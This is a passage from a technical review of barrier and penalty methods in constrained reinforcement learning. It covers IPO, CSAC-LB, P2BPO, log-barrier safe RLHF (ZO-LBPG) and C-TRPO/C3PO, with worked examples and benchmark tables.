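OmniSafe's version of IPO caps the weight on cost at a preset maximum, which amounts to extending the barrier linearly. The capped weight is the slope of a barrier that becomes a straight line once the margin below the cost limit shrinks to κ, the barrier weight, divided by that maximum. The weight stays at the maximum as the margin passes through zero, so a batch just over the limit gets nearly the same treatment as one just under it.

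Kervadec and colleagues' formula ties the cap to the barrier weight, while OmniSafe has a separate setting for each, so a user can choose a weak barrier inside the budget and a strong push outside it. A poorly chosen cap can also make the method fail. With a cap of 0.5, the risky-action agent at p = 0.50 still gains more from reward than it loses on cost, so it moves further over budget. The code has no separate recovery phase in which it ignores reward.

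OmniSafe's division by 1 + w, where w is the weight on cost, limits the size of the push. For the agent at p = 0.253 with w = 100, the slope becomes −99/101, or about −0.98, and a step with a learning rate of 0.05 moves p back to about 0.20 instead of to 0. The division also shortens steps towards the limit. With exact gradients in this example, it modestly raises the largest learning rate at which a step can never cross the limit, from 4η to about 5.8η, but it does not address noisy estimates of the margin.

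### CSAC-LB

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function*, combined the linear extension with soft actor-critic, or SAC. (This is a different group from the one that brought the exterior penalty to PPO.) SAC stores past experience in a buffer and reuses it, whereas PPO discards each batch after one round. It trains "critic" networks to predict the return Q_r(s, a) that follows an action, and a policy network, the actor, to choose actions with high predictions. A bonus rewards the actor for staying random. The new algorithm, CSAC-LB, adds critics that predict the future cost Q_c(s, a), and the actor minimises

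E[ α · log π(a | s) − Q_r(s, a) + ψ*(Q_c(s, a)) ]

where α weights the bonus for randomness. CSAC-LB needs no pre-training because ψ* has a value for any predicted cost, and its slope outside the limit points back. Clipping the logarithm at some large value would also avoid undefined numbers, but the slope beyond the clip would be zero, so the actor would ignore violations altogether. Zhang and colleagues do not aim for zero violations during training. They argue that an agent without prior knowledge has to visit unsafe states to learn where they are, and they want a good policy for later use. In the terms used here, that is safe convergence.

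The function ψ* differs from the linear extension in one important way. To remove the logarithm's small slope well within the limit, Zhang and colleagues set

ψ*(Q_c) = ψ( max(0, Q_c − d) − 1 )

For any cost up to d, the argument is −1 and the penalty is (1/t) · log 1 = 0, so ψ* is an exterior penalty by the definitions used here. Just above d the slope jumps to 1/t, and it rises to t as the overrun reaches 1 − 1/t². Zhang and colleagues use t = 2, so the slope starts at 0.5 and stays at 2 for overruns above 0.75. Where costs run into the tens, almost every overrun is in this linear range. Zhang and colleagues attribute quick recovery to a penalty that grows exponentially with violations, but their formula grows linearly in this range.

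This removes the barrier's bias, but it also removes the penalty on policies that are approaching the constraint. Milosevic and colleagues argue that a policy that reaches the constraint surface too early is more likely to get stuck in a local optimum, and that a penalty that slows its approach avoids this.

CSAC-LB also penalises the predicted cost of each sampled action, whereas the budget applies to the average over episodes. In the risky-action example, the risky action has Q_c = 1, which exceeds the budget by 0.75 and gives a penalty of 0.69. Ignoring the entropy bonus, the agent would always take this action at its reward of 1 and never take it if the reward were 0.6. The penalty therefore doesn't steer the policy towards the permitted mixture, which takes the risky action one time in four.

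Zhang and colleagues state, without printing the proof, that the gap between the optimal values of the constrained and penalised problems is at most 0. One direction is immediate, because the penalty is zero within the budget and so the penalised optimum cannot be lower than the best permitted return. But it can be higher. With a limit of 0 (the case they analyse) and a reward of 2 for the risky action, the penalty is about 1.19, so the agent takes the action and gains 0.81, while the best permitted return is 0.

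The experiments used two kinds of simulated task. In PointGoal1, from Safety Gym, a robot has to reach a goal and pays a cost of 1 for each step in contact with an obstacle. In the other, a four-legged Unitree A1 robot has to use little energy while keeping its speed within 20% of a target, either 0.375 or 0.9 metres per second. There were three baselines:

- SAC with a penalty of 30 in the reward for a violation.
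- SAC-Lag, which learns a Lagrange multiplier.
- WCSAC, which constrains the average of the worst half of cost outcomes instead of the overall average.

Zhang and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds, for 3 million steps on PointGoal1 and 1 million on the robot walking task. They report the results as curves, without final scores or the cost limit for each task. On PointGoal1, SAC and WCSAC had fewer violations than CSAC-LB, but only because they stayed near the starting position. SAC-Lag learned as good a policy as CSAC-LB but then got worse. Most steps on this task have no cost, so in many runs its multiplier drifted to nearly zero and the constraint had little effect on training. On the walking task, SAC and WCSAC learned a reasonable policy at the lower speed but failed at the higher one, where SAC fell over early to end the episode and some WCSAC runs broke down numerically.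 SAC-Lag stood still at both speeds. CSAC-LB learned to walk at the lower speed and gallop at the higher one.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a physical A1 without further training, and only CSAC-LB's could walk. It accelerated less than in simulation because the simulator did not model the rubber feet properly. The paper reports no cost measurements from the real robot.

The drifting multiplier convincingly explains SAC-Lag's failure, but any penalty with a fixed coefficient would avoid the drift. None of the baselines uses a plain exterior penalty with a slope of 2, so the experiments cannot show that the logarithmic part contributes anything. All methods also shared one set of general hyperparameters, which may have suited some better than others.

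In the journal version, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train two cost critics and use the larger prediction. An actor that favors actions with low predicted cost tends to choose those whose cost the critic underestimates, and taking the maximum of two predictions reduces this underestimation.

### P2BPO

Dey, Dasgupta and Dey (2024), in *P2BPO*, start from an exterior penalty and round off its corner. The name stands for permeable penalty barrier-based policy optimization, and "permeable" means that a little of the penalty leaks into the permitted side. The method builds on PPO and uses the softplus function

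softplus(y) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(β·y))

where y is the surrogate's prediction of the overrun, multiplied by 1 − γ. The slope of softplus is close to 0 deep inside the budget, exactly 0.5 at the limit and close to 1 far outside. A larger β makes the transition sharper, and as β grows softplus approaches max(0, y).

How far below the cost limit the penalty still has an effect depends on the scale of y. With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 25, a policy with zero cost has y = −0.25. At β = 10, which worked best in the experiments, the penalty's slope at that point is 0.076, about 15% of its slope at the limit. So with the formula as printed, the penalty affects policies across the whole budget. At β = 100, it would affect policies under the limit only if they were within a few units of cost of it.

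A slope of at most 1 is too weak for many tasks, and Dey and colleagues add a penalty parameter χ, which starts low and changes by the same rule as a learned Lagrange multiplier. Their printed objective omits χ, but their pseudocode updates it before every policy step, so the program presumably multiplies the softplus by it. What differs from the plain multiplier method is the rounded corner, which damps the oscillation. In the risky-action example, let p change at rate 1 − χ·σ, where σ is the slope of softplus at p − 0.25, and let χ change at rate α(p − 0.25). The system comes to rest at p = 0.25 and χ = 2, and near that point

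p″ = −(β/2) · p′ − (α/2) · (p − 0.25)

This adds damping proportional to β to the plain multiplier method, which oscillates like a spring. The agent still oscillates when β is small, but a very large β makes the penalty switch on and off within a narrow band, and noise in the cost estimates moves the agent back and forth across it.

Dey and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a simulated running humanoid. At β = 1 the cost curve resembled a sine wave, and at β = 100 it fluctuated strongly around the limit. At β = 10 the cost was steadier and the reward was higher, and raising β to 15 made little difference.

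The paper's theorem bounds the difference between the optimal values of the penalised and constrained problems by m · log 2/β. The theorem covers the objective without χ, and its proof follows IPO's, including the unstated assumption of convexity. It does not limit how far the policy's cost can exceed the budget. In the example with β = 10 and no χ, the best p is 1, which makes the policy's cost four times the budget. The two optimal values still differ by less than 0.0001, against a bound of 0.07.

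Dey and colleagues trained each method for 15 million steps with three seeds on eight simulated robot tasks, all with a cost limit of 25, then tested the policies for 128 episodes. The table gives average reward and cost for four of their nine methods.

| Task | IPO | PPO with exterior penalty | PPO with learned multiplier | P2BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Run | 1175 / 54 | 797 / 10 | 983 / 2.4 | 992 / 4.4 |
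| Humanoid Run | 4210 / 0 | 2562 / 0 | 1496 / 0 | 4632 / 0 |
| Ball Circle | 734 / 32 | 575 / 22 | 675 / 17 | 728 / 25 |
| Car Circle | 1276 / 41 | 527 / 17 | 1223 / 22 | 1275 / 25 |
| Point Goal | 22 / 37 | 6.2 / 28 | 15 / 20 | 12 / 27 |
| Car Goal | 24 / 42 | 10 / 19 | 14 / 21 | 15 / 22 |
| Point Button | 12 / 77 | 1.1 / 17 | 4.2 / 26 | 3.8 / 24 |
| Car Button | 6.6 / 143 | −1.9 / 23 | 0.7 / 41 | −0.2 / 24 |

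Among methods that stayed within the cost limit, P2BPO earned the highest reward on every task except Point Goal, where its cost was slightly over. Its lead over the learned multiplier was often small, about 1% on Ant Run and 4% on Car Circle, and on Car Button it stayed within the limit but earned a negative reward. Its cost was between 22 and 27 on six tasks, as expected from an update that settles only when cost equals the limit. The reported confidence intervals measure variation between test episodes, not between training runs.

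IPO, the only log-barrier method in the comparison, finished over the cost limit on seven of the eight tasks. An exact barrier optimum cannot exceed the limit, so the violations must come from the estimates, the updates or the treatment of policies over the limit. The paper's main text does not describe how its IPO baseline handles such policies. If the implementation capped the weight on cost too low, the finite-slope argument alone would explain costs like 143.

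### Smoothing by random perturbation

"Smoothing" has another meaning in the 2019 paper by Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour. They keep a true logarithm, with its unlimited slope, and smooth the objective and cost functions instead. These functions may have corners, and the algorithm cannot observe their gradients. They replace a function f with its average over small random changes to the parameters, f_ν(θ) = E[f(θ + νu)], where u is a random direction and ν sets the size of the change. The average has a gradient even where f has a corner, and the algorithm can estimate that gradient from the function's values at perturbed points.

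For example, max(0, x) has a corner at 0. If the perturbation is uniform between −ν and ν, the averaged function's slope rises linearly from 0 at x = −ν to 1 at x = ν.

The method keeps the logarithm, so it still needs a strictly feasible start, and the perturbed policies must also stay within the budget because the agent runs them. An agent at p = 0.20 can vary p by less than 0.05. At p = 0.249 it can vary p by less than 0.001, and differences in average cost that small are hard to tell from noise.

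## Barrier training from human judgments

A barrier method has to measure the margin because it divides by it. In simulated tasks, the environment returns a cost at each step and the agent adds them up. Developers who want a language model to be helpful but not harmful have no such numbers. They can only ask people which of two responses is better, or whether a response is acceptable. Researchers call training on these answers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

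Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a reward function from people's judgments of helpfulness and a separate cost function from their judgments of harmfulness, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains. It then uses PPO with a learned Lagrange multiplier to maximise average reward under a limit on average cost, but the policy can move back and forth across that limit during training.

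In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace the multiplier with a log barrier and learn neither function. They argue that a policy can exploit errors in a learned reward function, and that developers may evaluate or even deploy policies from the middle of training. Their algorithm, zeroth-order log-barrier policy gradient (ZO-LBPG), is "zeroth-order" because it estimates gradients by comparing outcomes.

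The state is the prompt and conversation so far, and the action is the response. Each response has hidden scores for helpfulness and for one or more kinds of harmlessness. The policy's expected score for each kind of harmlessness must reach a threshold, and the margin is the amount by which it exceeds that threshold. The objective is expected helpfulness plus the sum of η · log(margin) over the constraints.

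### Margins from yes-or-no answers

ZO-LBPG generates a batch of responses from the current policy and asks several people whether each one is harmless enough. It assumes that the chance of a "yes" depends on x, the response's harmlessness minus the threshold, through a known link function. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry form:

P(yes) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so x = log( p/(1 − p) )

where p is the share of people who answer "yes". The average of x over the batch is the estimated margin.

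In the risky-action example, an episode has a margin of 0.25 if the agent acts safely and −0.75 if it takes the risk. Judges would accept a safe episode 56% of the time and a risky one 32% of the time. Converting these shares back to margins and averaging them at p = 0.20 gives 0.8 · 0.25 − 0.2 · 0.75 = 0.05, the true margin. But because each answer carries little information, the agent needs more episodes than it would if it observed the cost directly, about four times as many with eight judges per episode and about 1.4 times as many with 64.

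If all the judges agree, the formula gives infinity. Chen and colleagues therefore extend the curve with straight lines beyond the range of vote shares that the scores allow. If scores can differ by at most 5, a unanimous "yes" counts as a difference of about 6.

The method depends heavily on the link function being right. If people are slightly lenient and accept 60% of responses that lie exactly on the threshold, every estimated margin is 0.4 too high. Extra judges do not help because they share the same leniency.

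### Gradients from pairs of responses

Without a reward function, there is no advantage to put into a policy gradient. ZO-LBPG instead changes the policy's d parameters by a small amount μ in a random direction v and generates a response from the changed policy. People compare this response with one from the original policy, judging separately which is more helpful and which is more harmless. The link function converts their answers into a difference in score. Multiplying this difference by (d/μ)·v and averaging over many pairs estimates the gradient.

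The factor 1/μ also magnifies noise, so both responses in a pair use the same random seed. In the risky-action example, suppose the policies have p = 0.20 and p = 0.22. With independent random numbers, their actions differ in about a third of pairs, mostly by chance. With a shared random number u, each policy takes the risk if u is below its p. Their actions then differ only when u falls between 0.20 and 0.22, which happens 2% of the time. For a language model, sharing a seed means using the same random numbers to pick tokens, so the two responses are identical until the changed parameters lead to a different token.

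Each pair also gets its own direction. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which Chen and colleagues use as their baseline, uses one direction per iteration. Its estimates are right on average over many iterations, but a single estimate can be badly wrong, so it can't certify that a particular update is safe. For example, if the direction is almost perpendicular to the harmlessness gradient, the estimate is close to zero no matter how many people answer.

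### Keeping the perturbed policies safe

Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee covers the iterates, but ZO-LBPG also runs hundreds of perturbed policies per iteration and shows their responses to people. Chen and colleagues therefore require every policy that collects data to satisfy every constraint.

The algorithm has three safeguards. It subtracts a confidence width from each estimated margin before dividing by it, as Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour's method does. It uses an adaptive step size, based on Ni and Kamgarpour's, so that no update can shrink a margin by more than half. It also keeps μ small enough that a perturbation can use up at most half of the smallest margin the theory guarantees.

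With high probability, every iterate then has margins of at least cη and every perturbed policy at least cη/2. The constant c falls exponentially with the number of constraints m:

c = 1.5 · ( ℓ/(18·m·L) )ᵐ

Here L bounds the length of the gradients, and ℓ is the rate from the extended Mangasarian-Fromovitz condition, which is at most L. The constant c is largest when ℓ = L, where it is 0.083 for one constraint and about 0.00001 for three. With η = 0.05 and three constraints, the guaranteed margin is therefore positive but at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is far too small to check by experiment.

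### Assumptions and the number of judgments

The safety proof assumes a known link function, control over the random seed, a policy that changes smoothly with its parameters, and the extended Mangasarian-Fromovitz condition. It also needs a known starting policy that satisfies every constraint with a positive margin. For this policy, Chen and colleagues suggest a reference model that has been fine-tuned on example responses and already meets every threshold.

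Two further assumptions give convergence to a nearly optimal policy. To get within about ε of the best permitted helpfulness, ignoring logarithmic factors, ZO-LBPG needs on the order of

ε⁻⁶ + d³·ε⁻⁵ responses and ε⁻⁸ + d⁵·ε⁻⁷ human judgments.

The ε⁻⁶ term matches the order of samples that Ni and Kamgarpour's method needs when it observes rewards and costs directly, and the extra factor of ε⁻² comes from the number of people who must judge each response. Halving ε multiplies the leading ε⁻⁶ and ε⁻⁸ terms by 64 and 256, respectively. These terms come from measuring the margins, and the terms with d come from estimating the gradients.

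Chen and colleagues stress that the leading terms do not depend on d. But ignoring constants, the d³ term is smaller than ε⁻⁶ only if ε is below 1/d³, which is about 0.002 for eight parameters and 10⁻²⁷ for a billion. For a neural network, the bound on lost helpfulness also contains an approximation error divided by c. With three constraints, dividing by c multiplies that error by at least 600,000.

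### The synthetic problem

The first experiment uses a random decision process with six states, three actions, γ = 0.85 and three harmlessness constraints that conflict with the reward. The highest return that satisfies the constraints is 5.31. Both methods train for 2,000 iterations with ten seeds, starting from the uniformly random policy, which has a return of 3.87 and margins of 0.52, 0.40 and 0.26. Simulated judges answer according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The low-noise setting has 64 judges per question, while the high-noise setting has 8 judges per question and a quarter as many responses.

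| Method | Noise | Iterates that violate a constraint | Smallest margin of an iterate | Smallest margin of a perturbed policy | Final return below optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | Low | 0% | 0.081 | 0.052 | 0.58 |
| ZO-LBPG | High | 0% | 0.127 | 0.048 | 0.93 |
| Primal-dual baseline | Low | 66.6% | −0.118 | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| Primal-dual baseline | High | 68.9% | −0.179 | −0.242 | 0.18 |

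ZO-LBPG never violated a constraint, but it closed only about 60% of the initial gap to the optimum in the low-noise setting and 35% in the high-noise one. The baseline closed 94% and 87%. The barrier can account for at most 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 of the remaining gap, so most of it comes from short steps and wide confidence bounds. Doubling the number of pairs reduced the gap from 0.58 to 0.48, and dropping the shared seeds raised it to 0.65.

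The baseline's average margin was close to zero in the second half of training, and its theory guarantees no more than that. Chen and colleagues tried four step-size settings for the baseline, and under each, between 33% and 83% of the iterates violated the constraint. Sharing seeds barely helped the baseline because its violations come from the oscillating multiplier, not noisy gradients.

In their experiment, Chen and colleagues replace the constants from the proof with values based on measurements. They calculate confidence widths from the observed spread of the samples and set the smoothness constant to five times the largest curvature measured along the runs. These are sensible choices, but a developer would need training runs to measure the curvature before relying on it for safety.

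### The language-model task

The second experiment trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters, on prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The model stays frozen, and training changes only eight numbers in a small adapter. These numbers shift the model's internal activations along directions that separate safe from unsafe responses and more helpful from less helpful ones. The adapter starts out steering towards safety, which gives a margin of 0.89 above the threshold of 2.25 on a harmlessness scale from 0 to 5.

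The Beaver-7B reward and cost models scored each response, and 256 simulated judges per question, rather than people, gave random answers based on those scores. Each method was trained for 300 iterations with three seeds, except for a single unconstrained run.

| Method | Iterates with a negative estimated margin | Smallest estimated margin | Helpfulness, last 100 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 0% | 0.025 | 2.74 |
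| Primal-dual baseline | 43.5% | −0.51 | 2.94 |
| Helpfulness only | 91.7% | −1.03 | 3.52 |

ZO-LBPG raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, while its margin to the limit fell from 0.89 to about 0.17, roughly one confidence width. The baseline was more helpful, averaging 2.86 even over only the iterates that stayed within the limit.

The smallest margin, 0.025, has a standard error of about 0.05, so it isn't enough on its own to establish that the policy was within the limit. But it is about the lowest value to expect from several hundred noisy measurements of a steady margin of 0.17. The evidence that the perturbed policies stayed within the limit is weaker. Chen and colleagues write that none of them was infeasible, but each policy produced a single response, and they checked the average over all 512 responses in an iteration. Some policies could have been over the limit while the average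 was within it. For the synthetic problem, by contrast, they report the smallest margin of any perturbed policy.

The simulated judges also follow the assumed link function exactly, so the experiment does not test what happens when real people deviate from it. One run uses about 157 million judgments to tune eight numbers, with 1,024 responses judged for harmlessness and 512 pairs judged on two questions. The method shows that barrier training from human answers can be safe in principle, but it would need far fewer questions to be usable with people.

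### What an average limit allows for single responses

All these margins are averages over responses. In the language-model task, a model whose responses scored 5, the best possible, half the time and 0, the worst, the other half would average 2.5. Its margin would be 0.25, wider than the one at which ZO-LBPG settled.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use the term "safety compensation" for safe responses offsetting unsafe ones in the average cost. In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, where anything above 0 is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets its limit although half of its responses are unsafe. They also fine-tuned a real model that started with an average cost under the limit although nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and training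 under the average constraint made it no safer.

A log barrier on the average has the same weakness, since making an already harmless response more harmless widens the margin as much as improving a harmful one by the same amount. Applying the barrier to each response instead doesn't work either, because a language model gives almost every possible response a nonzero probability, so a limit on every response it could produce leaves no strictly feasible policy to start from.

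Peng and colleagues use an exterior penalty instead. Each safe response in a batch contributes only its reward, while each unsafe one contributes its reward minus a multiplier times its cost, so safe responses cannot offset unsafe ones. This reduced the number of unsafe responses from the model that already met the average limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty in place of a learned multiplier. Other methods change the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* requires a probabilistic guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

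### Other barrier penalties in language-model training

In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) train a model on a fixed set of human comparisons. They maximise how often people prefer the model's responses on one criterion, while keeping that rate above a threshold on each of the others. One version of their objective uses a relaxed log barrier, which is Kervadec and colleagues' linear extension in different notation. Agnihotri and colleagues write that this version is comparable in theory to one with learned multipliers but does worse in practice, and their main algorithm uses the multipliers.

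*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the same barrier at greater length. The method sharpens the barrier in stages, as in the classical schedule. Both versions learn from existing comparisons, so neither has to run an unsafe policy during training, and only the final model has to satisfy the limit. The data can still be misleading, so Agnihotri and colleagues constrain a pessimistic estimate of each preference rate, much as ZO-LBPG subtracts a confidence width from its margins.

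They also name L3Ms, a 2025 method by Dhillon and colleagues that uses log barriers to add constraints to language-model training.

Some penalties called "barriers" are looser still. *Can you Finetune your Binoculars?* (2025), which trains a model so that its text carries a detectable watermark, limits the rise in a loss on real text with either an exponential or a squared penalty. The exponential penalty grows quickly past the limit but is finite everywhere, and the squared penalty is zero up to the limit. The researchers say that neither is an interior-point method, because they want to allow some violation.

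## Barriers that recede as the policy approaches the limit

A log barrier with a fixed weight keeps the policy from reaching the constraint limit, and a barrier that weakens during training needs a schedule. Milosevic and colleagues use the bias caused by a fixed weight as their main argument for C-TRPO, which builds the barrier into the trust region instead of the objective.

### A barrier in the distance between policies

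C-TRPO builds on TRPO, which maximises the surrogate return while keeping the new policy within a distance δ of the old one. The distance is the KL divergence, a measure of how differently the two policies distribute their actions, averaged over states. C-TRPO adds a second term with a weight β:

D_KL(π, π_k) + β · D_B(π, π_k) ≤ δ

Let b be the margin of the current policy π_k, and let a be the rise in cost that the surrogate predicts for the new policy π. The barrier divergence is then

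D_B = −log(1 − a/b) − a/b

This is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent. Here the function is the negative logarithm of the margin, and the tangent is taken at the old policy's margin. The divergence depends only on a/b, the fraction of the margin that the update would use.

| Share of the margin spent | 0% | 5% | 13.5% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
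| Barrier divergence | 0 | 0.0013 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 1.4 | Infinite |

With δ = 0.01 and β = 1, an update can therefore use up at most 13.5% of the margin, however strong the reward gradient is. For the risky-action agent at p = 0.20, the KL limit alone would allow a move to about 0.258, which is over budget. With the barrier term, it can move only to about 0.207.

The barrier term restricts only changes that affect cost. A policy with many parameters can still move as far as TRPO allows in directions that leave cost unchanged, so near the limit its updates turn parallel to it. In CPO, the limit affects an update only when the update would otherwise reach it. Milosevic and colleagues prove that C-TRPO's update approaches CPO's as β goes to zero.

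### Why no lasting bias remains

With a fixed barrier, the agent stops where the barrier's slope cancels the reward's. The barrier divergence has zero value and zero slope at the current policy, wherever that policy is, so it can't cancel the reward's slope there, and a small enough step towards higher reward is always permitted. The next update measures distance from the new policy, which has a smaller margin to the limit. If each update uses 13.5% of the remaining margin, the margin shrinks tenfold in about 16 updates but never reaches zero.

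Very small steps show how this relates to the central path. Without the KL term, p in the risky-action example rises at a rate of b²/β, and solving this equation gives

1/b = 1/b₀ + s/β

where b₀ is the starting margin and s is the training time. In this example, the ordinary barrier solution for a given t has a margin of 1/t. The agent therefore passes through the same points as a barrier method whose t rises steadily from 1/b₀, without anyone setting a schedule. In their later paper, Milosevic and colleagues call this an "adaptively receding barrier".

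For the idealised version with infinitely small steps, Milosevic and colleagues prove that the return converges to the best return possible within budget. If several policies achieve that return, the agent ends at the one closest to its starting policy under the new distance. That policy also uses up no more of the budgets than it has to. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions. It also assumes that the parameters can represent every policy and can change each action probability independently. A table of probabilities meets this condition, but a neural network with fewer parameters than the table has entries does not.

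### From the theory to the tested algorithm

The version that Milosevic and colleagues tested is not quite the one described above. It replaces the logarithm with the function x · log x, which performed better in their experiments. The divergence becomes

a + (b − a) · log(1 − a/b)

which tends to b, a finite number, as the predicted cost reaches the limit. Its slope still grows without bound, and that is enough for the theorem about the idealised version. But the cap on the share of the margin per update disappears when the margin is small. In the paper's scaling, where a budget of 25 becomes 0.25, the whole divergence is below δ = 0.01 once the margin is under one unit of cost. With β = 1, a single update can then spend nearly all of it.

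The algorithm also needs estimates of a and b. With the logarithm and a cap of 13.5%, an error in b alone would take the policy over the limit only if the batch overstated the margin more than sevenfold. There is no comparable tolerance for errors in a. Milosevic and colleagues added noise to the cost predictions on one task, a simulated four-legged "ant". Violations during training grew with the noise, while the reward fell slightly. They also found that the return starts to degrade for β above 1, partly because the barrier term is noisier than the KL term.

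The barrier term also slows movement away from the limit. With the logarithm, δ = 0.01 and β = 1, an update can widen the margin by at most about 15%. This may add to the tendency to get stuck at the limit, which the hysteresis in C-TRPO's recovery phase addresses. Instead of using a separate recovery phase, which it links to over-cautious policies, *SB-TRPO* (2025) blends the reward and cost steps in every update so that each update achieves a fixed fraction of the best available cost reduction.

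### C3PO

C-TRPO inherits the computational burden of TRPO, which scales poorly to large networks and batches, and it needs a recovery phase. Central path proximal policy optimization, or C3PO, keeps the limit on the share of the margin and drops the logarithm. Since the barrier divergence rises steadily with a/b, a cap on the divergence is the same as a cap on the share. C3PO therefore subtracts a linear penalty from the PPO objective:

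κ · max( 0, a − min(b, w·b) )

Here w is a number between 0 and 1. While the policy is within budget, the smaller of b and w·b is w·b, so the penalty is zero until the predicted rise in cost exceeds that share of the margin. The benchmark used w = 0.05, so a margin of 10 can fall to 9.5 after one update and to about 1 after 45. When the policy is over budget, b is negative and is the smaller number, so the penalty applies until the update has removed the whole predicted overrun.

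At w = 1 the penalty is the exterior penalty of P3O, which Zhang and colleagues built on PPO. They proposed it to replace IPO's log barrier, which they criticised for needing a feasible start, causing numerical problems as the penalty grows, and changing the solution. In the risky-action example, an agent at p = 0.10 that fully solves each P3O update, with exact estimates and a large enough κ, reaches 0.25 in one update. The first C3PO update moves it to 0.1075, and after 45 updates it is at 0.235.

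The slower approach should help when the estimates are noisy. Suppose the budget is 25, each batch measures average cost with a standard error of 1.5, and the agent always uses its full allowance. The update raises cost by 5% of the margin when the batch estimate is under budget, and lowers it by the entire overrun when the estimate is over. These changes cancel on average at a true margin of about 1.7. From there, the agent would cross the limit only if a batch overstated the margin 20-fold. With w = 1, the changes cancel at a margin of zero, and half of the iterates are over budget. This calculation assumes that the surrogate correctly predicts how each update changes cost.

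### What the exactness result covers

Milosevic and colleagues prove that C3PO's penalty is exact, like P3O's, so when κ exceeds the constraint's multiplier, it has the same solutions as a hard cap on the barrier divergence. Replacing the divergence with a straight line preserves the solutions only among updates that raise the predicted cost without reaching the limit. The two differ for updates that lower the predicted cost, because C3PO does not restrict those updates.

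Like the repaired bound for IPO, both results cover a single update and assume that the action probabilities are free variables and the advantages are known. But C3PO adjusts network parameters on minibatches and replaces the KL limit with PPO's clip. So the theorem does not bound the true cost of the next policy or show that a full training run ends at the best permitted policy. Milosevic and colleagues list theoretical guarantees among their future work.

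The multiplier that κ has to exceed can change from one update to the next. Zhang and colleagues set κ for P3O in two ways. One raises κ after every gradient step within an update, up to a maximum, and stops when the policy barely changes or has moved too far. The other standardises the advantages, and they found that one fixed κ then worked well across tasks. C3PO uses κ = 30, and its paper describes applying a linear schedule to the coefficient.

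### The benchmark

Milosevic and colleagues trained C3PO and seven other algorithms on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. They used five random seeds per task, 10 million steps per run and a cost limit of 25. The four locomotion tasks reward distance travelled and penalise high speed. The others mostly reward reaching a goal or pushing something to it, and penalise unsafe states. The table gives final reward and cost for six of the algorithms.

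| Task | C3PO | C-TRPO | CPO | PPO with learned multiplier | PPO with PID multiplier | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3043 / 15.0 | 3019 / 13.2 | 3106 / 25.1 | 3210 / 28.9 | 3205 / 26.2 | 3122 / 21.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 2458 / 13.3 | 2841 / 12.1 | 2824 / 23.1 | 3033 / 23.2 | 3036 / 26.5 | 3020 / 27.0 |
| Humanoid | 5389 / 1.2 | 5746 / 12.2 | 5569 / 16.2 | 5814 / 12.7 | 5877 / 20.3 | 5492 / 4.2 |
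| Hopper | 1674 / 9.9 | 1621 / 17.7 | 1696 / 25.7 | 240 / 38.8 | 1657 / 18.6 | 1633 / 14.6 |
| CarButton | 2.3 / 53.4 | 1.1 / 34.0 | 1.1 / 33.5 | 0.3 / 39.2 | −1.2 / 23.8 | 0.2 / 40.9 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 37.9 | 19.3 / 23.3 | 20.4 / 28.2 | 9.4 / 22.5 | 6.1 / 21.8 | 5.7 / 17.1 |
| RacecarCircle | 25.9 / 5.0 | 29.5 / 20.2 | 29.8 / 23.1 | 30.9 / 31.7 | 8.1 / 33.3 | 0.9 / 13.1 |
| PointPush | 4.5 / 20.2 | 1.0 / 25.3 | 0.7 / 28.9 | 0.6 / 18.2 | 1.0 / 22.8 | 0.7 / 14.1 |

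C3PO finished well under the limit on all four locomotion tasks but far over it on CarButton and PointGoal. CarButton was hard for all the methods, since only the PID method met the limit there and it earned a negative reward. The PointGoal result is stronger evidence against C3PO, because four of the other methods in the table met the limit on that task. C3PO's cost there varied by only 1.7 around its average of 37.9, so one bad seed does not explain the overrun. The size or schedule of κ is a more likely cause than w, because a w below 1 makes the penalty stricter than P3O's, and P3O finished at 17.1.

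The paper's summary chart partly hides the results on these two tasks because it shows interquartile means, which drop the highest and lowest quarter of each algorithm's 40 runs. CarButton and PointGoal account for a quarter of those runs, probably the quarter with the highest cost.

The table only partly supports the claim by Milosevic and colleagues that C3PO consistently earns more reward than earlier PPO-style penalty methods while keeping more strictly to the constraints. P3O earned more than C3PO on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, although its cost on HalfCheetah was slightly over the limit, and it had a lower cost than C3PO on CarButton and PointGoal. C3PO earned more than P2BPO on four tasks and less on the other four. The P2BPO baseline looks doubtful because it ended at a cost of 125 on CarButton, while Dey and colleagues had reported 24 for a task of that name. Milosevic and colleagues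 suggest that a missing penalty coefficient may explain its high costs.

Among the methods that met the limit, C3PO had the highest reward on Hopper and PointPush, though its 1% lead on Hopper was well within the spread between seeds.

### Does early feasibility raise the final reward?

Milosevic and colleagues argue that staying within the limit during training can increase final reward, contrary to the usual assumption that it reduces it. An agent that approaches the limit slowly, they argue, has time to find a better region before it can get stuck at a local optimum there.

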